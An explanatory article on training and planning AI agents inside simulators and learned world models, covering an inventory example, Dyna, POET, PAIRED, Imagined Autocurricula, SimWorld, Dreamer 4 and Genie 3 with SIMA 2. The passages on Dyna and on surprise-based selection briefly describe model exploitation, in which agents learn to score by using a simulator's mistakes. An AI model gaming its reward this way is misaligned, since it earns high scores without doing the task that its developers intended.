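# Open-ended simulation as a place to train AI agents and plan their actions, and the difficulty of simulating markets and other complex systems

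## What does it mean to train or plan inside a simulation?

In artificial intelligence, a simulator is anything that takes a situation and an action and returns what happens next. An agent is a system that observes a situation, acts and receives the consequences. It can practise in a simulator before acting in the real world, or use one to test a plan before carrying it out. This is useful mainly because many real-world attempts are slow or risky. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, observes that AI agents have overtaken people in games, mathematics and coding, where a failed attempt wastes little time and does little harm. In other fields, a robot moves in real time, a single trial in machine-learning engineering can take days, a scientific result can take months to confirm, and an agent practising in somebody's live account can move real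 money.

Engineers have long written simulators by hand. Researchers now also train them on data or have language models generate them, and they simulate websites, customers, markets and societies as well as robots and games. A simulator's usefulness depends on how well it represents the system, which is easy to check for chess and hard for an economy. The terms for discussing this come from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to earn more reward. A small shop is enough to introduce them.

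### A shop with one product

QuantEcon's *Inventory Management via Q-Learning*, a lecture in computational economics, describes a firm that sells one product and can store 20 units. In each period, the manager checks the stock and decides how much to order before customers arrive. The order comes in at the start of the next period. Each unit sells for 1 and costs 0.2, and every order carries a fixed charge of 0.8, whatever its size. Demand is random. In 70% of periods nobody wants the product, in 21% customers want one unit, and in 9% they want two or more. If a customer finds the product out of stock, the firm loses the sale.

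An agent now takes the manager's place. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which in this shop is only the number of units in stock. The *action* is the size of the order. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each step, here the period's profit. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it has observed, such as "when fewer than two units are left, order ten."

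The *transition* is the move from one state to the next. If $s$ is the stock, $a$ the order and $d$ the demand, the next stock is

$$s' = \max(s-d,\,0) + a.$$

The same order on the same stock can end in different places, because demand varies, so the transition is a probability: $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of the next state $s'$ given the state $s$ and the action $a$. With two units in stock and an order for five, the figures above give

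$$P(7 \mid 2,5)=0.70,\qquad P(6 \mid 2,5)=0.21,\qquad P(5 \mid 2,5)=0.09.$$

A simulator of the shop is a program that draws $s'$ with these probabilities and works out the profit.

The profits in those cases are −1.8, −0.8 and +0.2, an average loss of 1.41, while ordering nothing earns 0.39 on average. An agent that maximised only the current period's profit would never order, and would soon have nothing to sell. In reinforcement learning, the agent therefore maximises the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting slightly less: $r_1 + \beta r_2 + \beta^2 r_3 + \dots$, where QuantEcon sets $\beta$ to 0.98. Under the best policy by that measure, the agent lets the stock run low and then places one large order, which spreads the fixed charge over many units.

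An *observation* is what the agent sees, which can be less than the full state. The manager in the lecture can learn the full state by counting the stock, but real retailers often can't. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordering agent that, as of October 2025, Alibaba used for every product it sells on its Tmall platform, over a million combinations of product and warehouse. When an item sells out, the records show how many units sold but not how many more people wanted one. If a stock of three runs out by noon, the records show three sales whether the demand was three or thirty. Alibaba estimates the missing demand by extrapolating from the time at which the stock ran out. Besides the stock count, the state includes the goods due on each coming day, promotions, the season and recent social-media trends. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a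 survey of more than 400 works, writes the general case as a hidden state $x_t$ that gives rise to an observation $o_t$ with probability $O(o_t \mid x_t)$, and the policy has to work from the observations.

### Training and planning

A *rollout* is a sequence of simulated steps in which each step's output becomes the next step's input. If the shop starts with two units and orders five, and the simulator draws a demand of one, the shop ends the step with six units. The next step starts from those six, with a new order and a new draw of demand, and so on.

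In *training*, a great many rollouts change the policy. The agent in the lecture starts with no knowledge of the demand or the costs. It keeps a table with an entry $q(s,a)$ for every stock level and order, a running estimate of the total reward that follows from placing order $a$ at stock $s$ and acting well ever after. After each step it nudges the entry towards what has just happened:

$$q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \beta \max_{a'} q(s',a')\bigr),$$

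where $\alpha$ sets the size of the nudge. The agent mostly places the order with the highest entry, and now and then a random one, without which it might never find out about the alternatives. After 10,000 steps the policy is poor. After a million it still differs noticeably from the best one, and after five million it produces nearly the same pattern of stock. At one step a day, five million steps come to more than 13,000 years, so no shop could supply the practice itself.

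In *planning*, the agent uses rollouts to choose its next action and leaves its policy unchanged. With two units left on a Monday evening, it could simulate the next two months a hundred times for each order size of zero, five and ten, following its usual rule after the first step. It would then place the order that earned the most on average, discard the results, and run new simulations on Tuesday. The word "rollout" comes from backgammon, where programs evaluate a position by playing it out many times with new dice rolls.

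Training does the computation in advance, so the agent can later act without the simulator. Planning needs the simulator for each decision, but the simulator only has to be accurate about futures that can follow from the present state. A problem that is small and fully known can be solved without simulation. QuantEcon also computes the shop's best policy directly, in 623 passes over the 21 stock levels, because the manager in that exercise knows the probabilities. Simulation becomes useful when there are too many states to list, or when a program can draw an outcome but cannot give its probability.

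### Sutton's Dyna loop

Training and planning can share one learned model. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, presented Dyna, a design in which a single process works alternately on the world and on a model that the agent has learned of it. His 1991 paper, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, is the one that later researchers usually cite. In the shop, the version called Dyna-Q would run like this:

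1. Look at the stock and place an order, usually the best one according to the table and occasionally a random one.
2. Note the profit and the next stock, and update the table with the rule above.
3. Record in the model that this stock and this order led to this profit and this next stock.
4. Pick at random a stock level and an order that have come up before, look up in the model what followed, and update the table as if it had just happened. Repeat this $n$ times.
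5. Return to the first step with the new stock.

So one real day yields $n+1$ updates. In a 47-square maze often used to teach the method, an agent needed about 25 trips to reach near-best performance without simulated updates, and about three with 50 simulated updates per real move. The basic version stores only the last outcome for each pair of state and action. This suits a maze, where the same move from a given square always leads to the same place. For the shop, the model would have to count how often each outcome followed each pair.

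Sutton called the simulated updates planning, but they are training in the sense above because they change the stored policy. The agent then reads its next order from the table without looking ahead. If it instead chose the order by running a few rollouts through the same model, it would also be planning in the narrower sense. Sutton's 1991 abstract already described the learned models as "ofttimes incorrect". An agent that practises on an incorrect model can learn to score well by using the model's mistakes, a failure known as model exploitation.

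Yang proposes the same loop on a larger scale. Agents would practice mostly in a learned model, act in the real world sparingly, and use the data they collect there to correct both the model and the policy.

### Where the simulator comes from

A simulator's rules can be written by hand, like those of the lecture's shop, which is *hand-coded* in a few lines. Retailers often combine written rules for the bookkeeping with demand replayed from past records. *Deep Inventory Management* (2022) turned historical data into a simulator for training an ordering agent, then tested the agent against the existing system of one of the world's largest supply chains. The agent held about 12% less stock, with no statistically significant change in revenue. Replaying past demand makes sense as long as the shop's orders would not have changed what customers wanted.

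When nobody can write the rules, a program can learn them from records of states, actions and outcomes. The result is usually called a *world model*, though a survey by Chu and colleagues points out that the term's meaning varies by field. In reinforcement learning it means a model of transitions, while in computer vision it often means a generator of video or 3D scenes. Dreamer, a line of agents that practise in rollouts of a model they have learned, uses the term in the reinforcement-learning sense. The survey also distinguishes a model that predicts one step from a model fit for rollouts, which has to stay usable over many steps, respond sensibly when the action changes, and obey the rules of its domain. A learned model of a shop could forecast tomorrow's stock well but still predict negative stock after a simulated year.

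The records a model is trained on matter as much as how it learns from them. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) gives the example of a retailer whose past stock sat mainly in New York City. The retailer's data contain no examples of what happens when stock is spread over several warehouses, so a model trained on them might fail for a policy that spreads stock this way.

A *language world model* is a language model that writes what the environment would return after an action. Suppose the agent emails a supplier to ask for an early delivery. Nobody has written code to simulate the supplier, and the shop may have only a few old emails, but a language model can read the exchange so far and write a plausible reply, which becomes the agent's next observation. Yang describes simulators of this sort for customer-service agents, where the language model plays the customer, and for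 computer use, where a model can write the code of a mock application for the agent to click through. These models have also learned from data, but mostly from general text. They can therefore produce a reply to an action that nobody has tried in this shop, but it may be impossible to check that reply against the shop's own records.

### Dynamics, rewards and tasks

A simulator used for training has to supply rewards and tasks as well as dynamics. Yang defines a world model as estimates of the dynamics $\hat T$, the rewards $\hat R$ and the distribution of tasks $\hat G$. Any of these estimates can be wrong even if the other two are accurate.

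In the dynamics of Alibaba's training simulator, every order arrives after a fixed number of days. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that if real delivery times were highly random, a policy trained this way might fail to keep enough in stock. A simulator can also track stock perfectly and still give the wrong rewards. The profit formula in the lecture omits storage costs, so a shop that pays for cold rooms would train its agent to hold too much stock. Inventory theory normally sets one penalty for each unit of unmet demand and another for each unit left over, but those penalties are hard to estimate, and unmet demand leaves no record. Alibaba instead trains on two things it can measure, the share of days that end with the item sold out and the average time a unit stays in stock, combined using weights that someone has to choose.

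In this setting, each task is a product with its own demand, delivery time and margin. One product can sell ten units a week and another 10,000. A simulator that includes only fast-selling domestic goods could model the dynamics and profits perfectly and still leave the agent unprepared for a slow-selling import.

For this reason, Yang asks for separate tests of each part as well as an overall test, in which the trained agent is put to work in the real world. The overall test is the most faithful measure of a simulator's usefulness, but a bad result does not show which part was at fault.

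### Fidelity, abstraction and open-endedness

*Fidelity* is how closely a simulator's responses match those of the real system. *Abstraction* is deliberately leaving out detail to simulate at a coarser level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Networks* (2023) contrasts work that artfully simplifies the model until the best policy takes a simple form with work that concentrates on building a faithful simulator. Xie and colleagues do some of both. They replay real demand, but they treat units as divisible and allow orders only on a fixed schedule. In their experience, making training easier helped more than a more complex inventory model would have.

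The *sim-to-real gap* is the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on the real system. If policy $\pi$ earns $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ in the simulator and $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ in the shop, the gap is $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$. In robotics, it arises because rendered images differ from camera images and simulated physics differs from real physics. Unlike fidelity, the gap depends on the policy as well as the simulator, because the simulator's errors matter only in the states that the policy reaches. For example, a simulator that models empty shelves badly adds little to the gap for an agent that keeps the shelves full.

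*Open-ended simulation* keeps producing new situations to learn from instead of drawing on a fixed set. This requires more than an endless stream of data. The program in the lecture can sample new demand forever, but the shop and its customers stay the same, and after five million steps the agent has little left to learn. For the agent to keep learning, the simulator would have to change the task, for example by adding a second product or a rival shop. Yang assigns this job to the task distribution and describes a world model as a generator of curriculum. In one robotics example, image-editing tools insert new objects into a scene, each with a new instruction. The dynamics and rewards must also work for the new tasks. A program that adds a rival shop, for instance, needs a rule for how customers behave when there are two shops.

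## What would an endless supply of simulated worlds give an agent?

An endless supply of simulated worlds would give an agent easy access to varied practice. Advocates hope the agent would gain experience that is too slow or dangerous to collect in reality, and learn skills that still work in places it has never seen. Whether it learns such skills depends heavily on how the system chooses its training worlds.

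### The cost of practising in reality

Slow actions delay training and also make their results harder to learn from. Large training systems run many copies of an agent at once and send the results to a central program, which updates the policy. Yang points out that if an action takes hours, the policy may have changed many times before the result arrives. Training algorithms correct for this by weighting the result by $\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid o)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)$, which compares how likely the new and old policies are to take that action. Small changes compound, so if each update makes the action 2% more likely, the ratio passes 1.2 after ten updates and 7 after a hundred. Common algorithms ignore increases in the ratio beyond about 1.2, so they may learn nothing from a late result. Without that limit, a few results with very large weights would dominate the update.

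An agent cannot undo some actions, such as sending a payment from a live account. Yang proposes that agents practice on mock applications, which avoid that danger. But these only approximate the real backend, and Yang concedes that an agent trained on them may still struggle with the live system.

Simulation can also supply events that real records rarely contain. A shop's main supplier might go bankrupt once in twenty years, but a simulation can include a bankruptcy in every tenth rollout. This is easiest with hand-written rules, because a model trained on the shop's own records would have at most one bankruptcy to learn from. Yang lists rare, high-stakes failures among the things that customer-service simulators still model poorly.

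Yang also considers ways to train agents without practice. An agent can imitate recordings of experts, but those are expensive to collect, and agents trained this way often fail on unfamiliar tasks. It can also learn a policy directly from old logs, but it has to be pessimistic about any action the logs don't cover, and the policy usually works for only one task, whereas a world model trained on the same logs could be used for many. The world model could also predict how long an action will take, so that an agent tries quick experiments before committing to one that takes hours.

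Agents can learn the wrong thing if they train in too few worlds, however much they practise. *The Era of Multi-Agent Imagined Experience* (Guzel, 2026) describes how this happened with the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a widely used test of teamwork. Agents memorised its fixed scenarios, so more practice on them would have raised scores without improving teamwork. Researchers had to build a successor that generates new scenarios.

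### Courses and walkers that evolve together

Varying the worlds at random is a poor remedy, because many random worlds are trivial or hopeless. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let the worlds and the agents evolve together. Each agent controls a simulated two-legged walker, and each world is an obstacle course with five adjustable properties: the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps, the height and number of the steps, and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker, then repeats a cycle:

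1. Copy courses on which the resident walker scores at least 200, and change some of their properties at random. A score of 230 counts as solving a course.
2. Try a copy of the resident walker on each new course, and discard the course if the score is below 50 or above 300. Give priority to the courses least like any that came before.
3. Train every walker on its own course.
4. Try the walkers on each other's courses, and replace a resident if a visitor does better.

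When Wang and colleagues switched off the exchanges between courses, POET solved no courses in the hardest category. In one such exchange, a copy of a walker that had learned to cross flat ground on its knees moved to a course with stumps, where it eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then brought the upright walker back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349 with further training. The kneeling walker reached 309 with the same amount of further training.

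When new walkers were trained from scratch on each of five difficult courses from POET, none scored above 40. They had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle because they lost 100 points for falling. Training on steadily harder courses leading up to a target often worked for the easier targets but failed on the hard ones, even with as much computation as POET had used.

These comparisons favour POET, since every target was a course that POET had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. This is a general weakness of searching for novelty, because new situations are not necessarily relevant ones. A shop simulator built on the same principle could produce endless strange shops and never produce the late delivery that the owner is worried about.

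*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), a later version, counts a course as new if the existing walkers rank in a different order on it than on earlier courses. For example, a walker that holds one leg in the air comes last on flat ground, where the habit wastes energy, but first among high stumps. This test helps to exclude courses that merely look different. But it depends only on how the walkers rank, so a course can pass it and still be unlike any ground that a real robot will cross.

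The original POET would also have run out of new kinds of obstacle, because its five properties allow only so many. The 2020 version uses a neural network to draw the terrain in much finer detail, which gives far more shapes of ground. But a generator can vary only what it already represents, and this one represents only terrain, so it will never produce a door or a second walker, however long it runs.

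### Choosing worlds by regret

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, choose worlds by *regret*, the best achievable score in a world minus the agent's own score there. Suppose an agent is learning to find its way to a goal, and a generator can offer it three mazes:

| Maze | Agent's score | Best achievable score | Regret |
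|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Winding corridor | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Goal walled in on all sides | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A generator that minimizes the agent's score would wall in the goal, and the agent would learn nothing. One that places walls at random would mostly produce fairly open rooms. Of these layouts, regret is highest for a corridor that the agent handles badly but could learn to handle well.

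The best achievable score is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues train a second agent to estimate it. In their system, PAIRED, a generator places a maze's walls, start and goal, and both agents try the maze several times. The estimated regret is the second agent's best score minus the first agent's average. Training rewards the generator and the second agent for raising the estimated regret and the first agent for lowering it. Because quicker solutions score higher, the estimated regret tends to be largest in the easiest maze that the second agent can solve and the first cannot, so the mazes get harder as the first agent improves. However, if a maze is solvable but both agents fail, the estimated regret is zero and the generator gets no reward for proposing it.

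Dennis and colleagues proved that a policy that minimises its largest regret succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that some single policy can do this and that the gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the spread of rewards within either group. Training on random or worst-case mazes offers no such guarantee. Actual training may never reach the ideal policy, but the experiments also favoured PAIRED. The agents were tested, without further training, on mazes that people had designed. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents trained on worst-case mazes and none for agents trained on random mazes. In another, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others never did.

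A rule that takes less computation is to pick tasks that the agent solves about half the time. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the variance of its results is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$, 0.09 at $p=0.9$, and zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails. Reinforcement learning favours actions that led to better results over those that led to worse ones, so the agent learns little from ten identical failures. POET's band of scores from 50 to 300 is a rough version of this rule. However, if a task depends on a coin toss, the agent's success rate will stay at one half, and the rule will keep selecting the task even though there is nothing in it to learn.

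A task can also be at the right difficulty but pointless, as when an agent that has learned to collect three pieces of wood moves on to four, then five. OMNI, which Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune introduced in 2023, uses a language model to pick out the learnable tasks that are interestingly different from those the agent has mastered. In OMNI-EPIC (2024), by Faldor, Zhang, Cully and Clune, the language model also writes the code for each new task, including the test for success. This greatly extends the range of tasks the generator can represent. It does less to make the tasks relevant, because the language model's judgments of what is interesting come from human writing, and many things that interest people don't resemble the job an agent will have to do.

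### Selecting practice inside a learned model

The worlds in POET, PAIRED and OMNI-EPIC run on code, but *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of selection inside a learned world model. The researchers used seven video games from Procgen, a benchmark in which a program generates the levels. For each game, they recorded a million steps of play on 200 levels by expert, half-trained and random agents, and trained a world model on the recordings. The model produces the next frame from the last four frames and actions, starting with noise and cleaning it up in five passes. A separate network predicts the reward and whether the game has ended. The researchers then froze both networks, trained an agent entirely on their output, and tested it in the real games on levels not in the recordings.

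What the system selects is a starting frame from the recordings and a number of steps to play on from it. Half the time it draws a new pair at random, and half the time it goes back to an earlier one, with preference for those that surprised the agent pleasantly. It measures surprise at each step as

$$\delta = r + \beta V(s') - V(s),$$

where $V$ is the agent's estimate of the total reward still to come. If the agent expected 2 from a position, and after one step the reward and the new estimate add up to 5, the surprise is +3. The system averages the positive surprises over an episode and ignores the negative ones. A good surprise suggests that the agent has underrated a situation and has more to gain there, so the score serves as a cheap substitute for regret.

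The table gives the average score on new levels over three training runs. The first column of scores shows the best of six methods that learned directly from the recordings. In most games, the best method was plain imitation.

| Game | Best method without a world model | World model, random practice | World model, selected practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
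| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

With selection, the agent beat the best of the other methods by 17% to 47%. Random practice in the same world model did only about as well as those methods, and slightly worse in two games. Almost all of the improvement here therefore came from choosing what to play, and very little from unlimited imagined play by itself. In CoinRun, the system began to favour longer episodes after about four million of the five million training steps, though nobody had told it which episodes were hard.

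The absolute results are modest. An agent scores 10 points for reaching the coin in a CoinRun level, so the best agent's average score means it still failed on almost two levels in five. The imagined episodes were also short, lasting between 5 and 22 steps in the random-practice comparison. The new levels came from the same seven games, so the experiment tested whether skills carry over to new arrangements of familiar things. Güzel and colleagues note that the quality of the imagined worlds depends on the diversity of the recordings. They see larger world models as the way forward, including Google DeepMind's Genie, which generates worlds an agent can move through.

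The surprise score may also steer the agent toward the world model's errors. If the model gives a reward by mistake, the agent receives more reward than it predicted, and the system sends it back to train there again. The study did not measure how often this happened.

### Endless cities with one economy

An agent that has to earn a living needs more than new terrain. *SimWorld* (Ren, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator of whole cities, built on the video-game software Unreal Engine 5. A program lays out roads, lines them with buildings and adds street furniture, without limit. Users or agents can then change the city in plain language, for instance by asking for a red sports car next to the hospital. If the library has no such car, an AI model generates one.

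The simulated cities differ mostly in their scenery. Each has its own street plan, but drivers in every city steer by the same formula and choose their turns from preset probabilities. To show what the simulator can do, Ren and colleagues had language models work as couriers, who bid for orders, carry or share them, and spend their earnings on drinks and scooters. These experiments all used a single map. In three runs with 20 couriers each, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most on average, about 69 units of money, but their results varied widely and they sometimes bought scooters they never used. Gemini 2.5 Flash earned 42, with much steadier results, and GPT-4o mini earned nothing.

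Other runs changed the economy. The couriers spent more time idle when more orders were available, and bid less aggressively when they started with more money. Human couriers might do the same, but Ren and colleagues did not compare the two. They also trained no agents in SimWorld, so the study demonstrates a place to practise but doesn't measure how much practising there helps an agent. A simulator of this kind would need varied customers and pay rules, as well as varied streets, to prepare an agent for real delivery work.

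### The case for real experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, also want agents to learn by acting, but they want most of that experience to be real. They credit simulators with the great successes of reinforcement learning, from backgammon to StarCraft, but observe that those agents never moved beyond simulation to real problems. They describe simulated problems as closed, with one precisely defined reward, and real problems as open-ended, with many rewards that seem ill-defined. A game of Go ends with a winner, while a health assistant has to rely on heart rate, hours of sleep and the user's own reports of feeling tired.

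Silver and Sutton also argue that a strong enough agent will outgrow any static procedure for generating data. This objection applies only partly to POET and PAIRED, because their tasks change as the agent improves. It applies more to Imagined Autocurricula, where the choice of practice adapts but the world model stays frozen. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on the human thought of 300 years ago, which would have reasoned about physics as Newton did and would have needed to run experiments to get any further. A simulator written at that time would have contained Newton's laws, so practice in it would only have confirmed them.

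Silver and Sutton still leave room for simulation. Their health assistant would use a world model to predict how joining a gym might affect the user's sleep, then correct the model as results came in. Yang recommends a similar loop but would keep slow real-world actions to a minimum, while Silver and Sutton accept the delay. A new drug, for example, would still need trials that cannot finish overnight, and they suggest that such delays could naturally limit how fast AI systems improve themselves.

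Their example from mathematics avoids the dispute. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another hundred million by working with a program that checks proofs. AlphaProof can use the checker as freely as a simulator, and there is no sim-to-real gap because a proof that passes is a real proof, but nobody has a checker like that for a shop or a hospital.

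Guzel, who led the paper Imagined Autocurricula, makes Silver and Sutton's argument for learning from experience on behalf of Odyssey, a company that builds world models, but proposes that the experience can be imagined. When several agents learn in the same world, each one's progress makes the problem harder for the others, so new challenges keep arising without a designer. This addresses the worry about static data better than the worry about relevance, because agents that play only each other can perfect tactics that no outsider would use. Odyssey also has an agent explore game environments to find the world model's mistakes, which then become training data. This works because the model's predictions can be checked against the actual games. Guzel hopes that such methods will one day train search-and-rescue teams, and points out that these teams can't practise on a thousand failed rescues.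 The lack of real examples would also make it hard to find the errors in a simulated rescue.

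## Do skills learned in generated 3D worlds carry over?

An agent trained in a generated world might use its skills in the game that world imitates, in other generated worlds, or in reality. The evidence is strongest for transfer to the imitated game. Evidence for transfer to other generated worlds comes mainly from one early experiment, and to reality from a small number of robot studies.

### How Dreamer 4 learns from recordings

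Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to play Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a landscape made of blocks, gather materials and craft tools. The training data came from 2,541 hours of play by hired players, with a record of every key press and mouse movement. The agent had no contact with the game itself until the final test. It learned in four steps:

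1. **Compress the video.** Each frame consists of nearly 700,000 numbers. One network learns to squeeze a frame into about 8,000 numbers and rebuild the picture from them.
2. **Predict the next frame.** A second network takes the compressed frames so far and the player's actions, and generates the next compressed frame. This is the world model.
3. **Add a policy and a reward model.** Small extra networks learn to predict what the player did next and whether the player completed a given task, such as mining iron ore. At this stage the policy only imitates people.
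4. **Practise in imagined rollouts.** Starting from a recorded moment, the policy picks an action, the world model generates the next frame, and the reward model scores it. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy while the world model stays frozen.

In the second step, the network learns by cleaning up frames that the researchers have mixed with noise:

$$\tilde z = (1-\tau)\,z_0 + \tau z_1.$$

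Here $z_1$ is the real compressed frame, $z_0$ is pure noise, and $\tau$ runs from 0 for all noise to 1 for a clean frame. The network receives the mixture $\tilde z$, along with the earlier frames and actions, and must predict $z_1$. Many video generators learn to predict the difference $z_1 - z_0$ instead. Hafner and colleagues found that this caused subtle errors, which built up when the model generated a long video frame by frame. On a standard measure of distance from real video, where lower is better, their full design scored 57 when predicting the clean frame and 124 when predicting the difference.

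The model also had to be fast, because reinforcement learning uses a great many rollouts. The starting design cleaned up each frame in 64 passes and produced less than one frame per second on a single graphics processor. The final version needs four passes and produces 21 frames per second, slightly more than the game itself.

A world model trained on skilled play can easily predict success too often. If it were told that the agent's task was to mine a diamond, it might learn that players with this task tend to find diamonds, and predict one regardless of what the agent did. Hafner and colleagues therefore hide the task from the part of the network that predicts frames. In the third step, they also train the policy on clips in which a player completed a task, but train the frame predictions on an ordinary sample that includes failures and aimless wandering.

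The fourth step makes an action more likely if the result was better than the agent estimated and less likely if it was worse, regardless of the size of the difference. A penalty keeps the policy close to the one that imitates people. This should also keep the agent away from odd situations that no player recorded, where the world model's predictions would be unreliable.

### Back to the real Minecraft

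Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in the actual game over 1,000 one-hour episodes. Each episode began in a new, randomly generated landscape with nothing in the agent's inventory. The researchers gave the agent a fixed list of tasks, so it did not have to work out the route to a diamond. The list started with mining ten logs, crafting planks and crafting a table, and continued up to the iron pickaxe that diamonds require.

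The table shows the percentage of episodes in which an agent obtained each item. The first two agents only imitated the recorded players. One started from Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on images and text, and the other started from Dreamer 4's world model.

| Item | Imitation, from Gemma 3 | Imitation, from the world model | Dreamer 4, with imagined practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
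| Iron ore | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron ingot | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Imagined practice made almost no difference to crafting a stone pickaxe, which the imitating agent could already do reliably. For the iron pickaxe, it raised the success rate by 12 percentage points and cut the average time in successful episodes from 17 minutes to 13. But much of the gain came before any imagined practice. An agent that imitated the same players without first learning to predict video crafted an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of episodes, compared with 16.9% for the one built on the world model. Learning how the game responds to actions evidently helped the agent choose them.

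In the Procgen games tested in Imagined Autocurricula, randomly chosen imagined practice added very little. Dreamer 4 does not adapt practice to the agent's progress, but it does not choose starting points purely at random. Half come from recordings in which a player completes one of the listed tasks, so the agent often begins close to a reward.

Dreamer 4 found diamonds in seven episodes out of a thousand. It was the first agent to find them after learning only from recordings, but earlier agents had done so by practising in the game. Dreamer 3 found them after 1,400 hours of play without any human examples, though crafting was simplified for it. OpenAI's VPT combined recordings with 194,000 hours of practice in the game. Without that practice, VPT only occasionally got as far as a wooden pickaxe, even after learning from 270,000 hours of YouTube video.

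These results show that skills can carry over from a learned copy of a game to the game itself. The test used new landscapes but the same blocks, tools and rules as the recordings. Hafner and colleagues did not test the agent in any other game.

### People playing inside the model

A world model can produce convincing video and still respond wrongly to unusual actions. To check for this, Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside three world models of Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard. The player attempted 16 tasks, such as digging a pit, riding a boat and building a wall three blocks high and three wide. The player completed 14 of them in Dreamer 4's model, compared with five in the large version of Oasis and none in Lucid-v1, two earlier models.

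After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis wrongly filled in large structures that nobody had built. An agent practising there might learn that it can get a whole wall by placing the first few blocks.

Dreamer 4's model retains only the last 9.6 seconds, about six times as long as the earlier models. If an agent puts down a furnace, walks away and returns after 15 seconds, the model has to generate what is there without any record of the furnace. Items in the inventory also sometimes blur or turn into something else. Hafner and colleagues describe the model as far from a full clone of the game.

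The fixed list of tasks makes these limits less damaging. An agent can practise chopping a tree or using a furnace in a few seconds of play, without a memory of the whole trip. Dreamer 4's training also favours quick results, because it counts each reward 0.3% less for every frame of delay. A reward 17 seconds away has little more than a third of its full weight. Making an iron pickaxe takes many minutes, and the agent follows the list from one task to the next. Without such a list, it would also have to learn the order of the tasks, which is hard to practise in a simulation that loses track of earlier events. Hafner and colleagues name long-term memory and the automatic discovery of goals as next steps.

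### Video without a record of the controls

Most video comes without a record of the commands that would reproduce the actions it shows. A cooking video shows a hand picking up a pan, but it doesn't include the commands that would make a robot's hand do the same. If every hour of training video needed such a record, nobody could build a world model from web video.

Hafner and colleagues measured how much action data the model needs. They trained versions of it on all the Minecraft video but included the players' actions for only some of it. They then scored how closely short generated clips matched what really happened, with 0% set by a model trained without actions and 100% by a model trained with all of them. With ten hours of actions, the model scored 53% for pixel accuracy and 75% for visual structure. With 100 hours, about 4% of the total, it scored 85% and 100%.

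A second experiment supplied actions only for the Overworld, the part of Minecraft with forests, deserts and oceans. It then tested the model in the Nether, an underworld of lava and red blocks, and in the End, a region of yellow blocks and black towers. The model had been trained on video of both places, but without the matching actions. It reached 76% on pixel accuracy and 80% on structure. In an earlier trial, a model trained on no video of the Nether generated it poorly. What the model learned about the effects of key presses in the Overworld therefore carried over to the other two places, but it needed video of those places.

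These percentages come from 16-frame clips, which cover less than a second of play. Hafner and colleagues did not train an agent in a model trained on so few actions, so the experiment doesn't show how well such an agent would play.

### SIMA 2 in Genie 3's worlds

Dreamer 4's model covers one game, whereas Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, generates a new world from a description or a picture and lets a user move around in it. Its developers present it as a way to train agents on an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated worlds in the abstract of the NeurIPS talk *Keynote #9 Genie 3*.

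*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) tried this on a small scale. SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent built on Gemini, the company's family of language models. It plays 3D games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. It learned from recordings of human players and from reinforcement learning in ten hand-coded environments, seven of them commercial video games. Without this training, the two Gemini models that the team tested completed only 3% and 7% of tasks in those environments.

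The team used two other Gemini models to let SIMA 2 improve without human examples. One proposes a task that seems achievable in the current scene. SIMA 2 attempts it, and the other model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The team then trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeats the process.

In the Genie 3 experiment, the agent trained in urban worlds and was tested in natural ones. The tasks mostly involved finding the way to something, such as a lollipop in a candy shop during training or a red mushroom in the test. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. The trained agent also scored higher than the original SIMA 2 on most of the test tasks.

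Moving the agent from city streets to countryside tests whether its skills carry over to new scenery. But Genie 3 generated both sets of worlds. If it misrepresents how people walk or how objects collide, the agent could have learned those mistakes in the city and benefited from them in the countryside. The SIMA Team did not report testing this agent in an ordinary game or on a robot, and they call the experiment a preliminary example.

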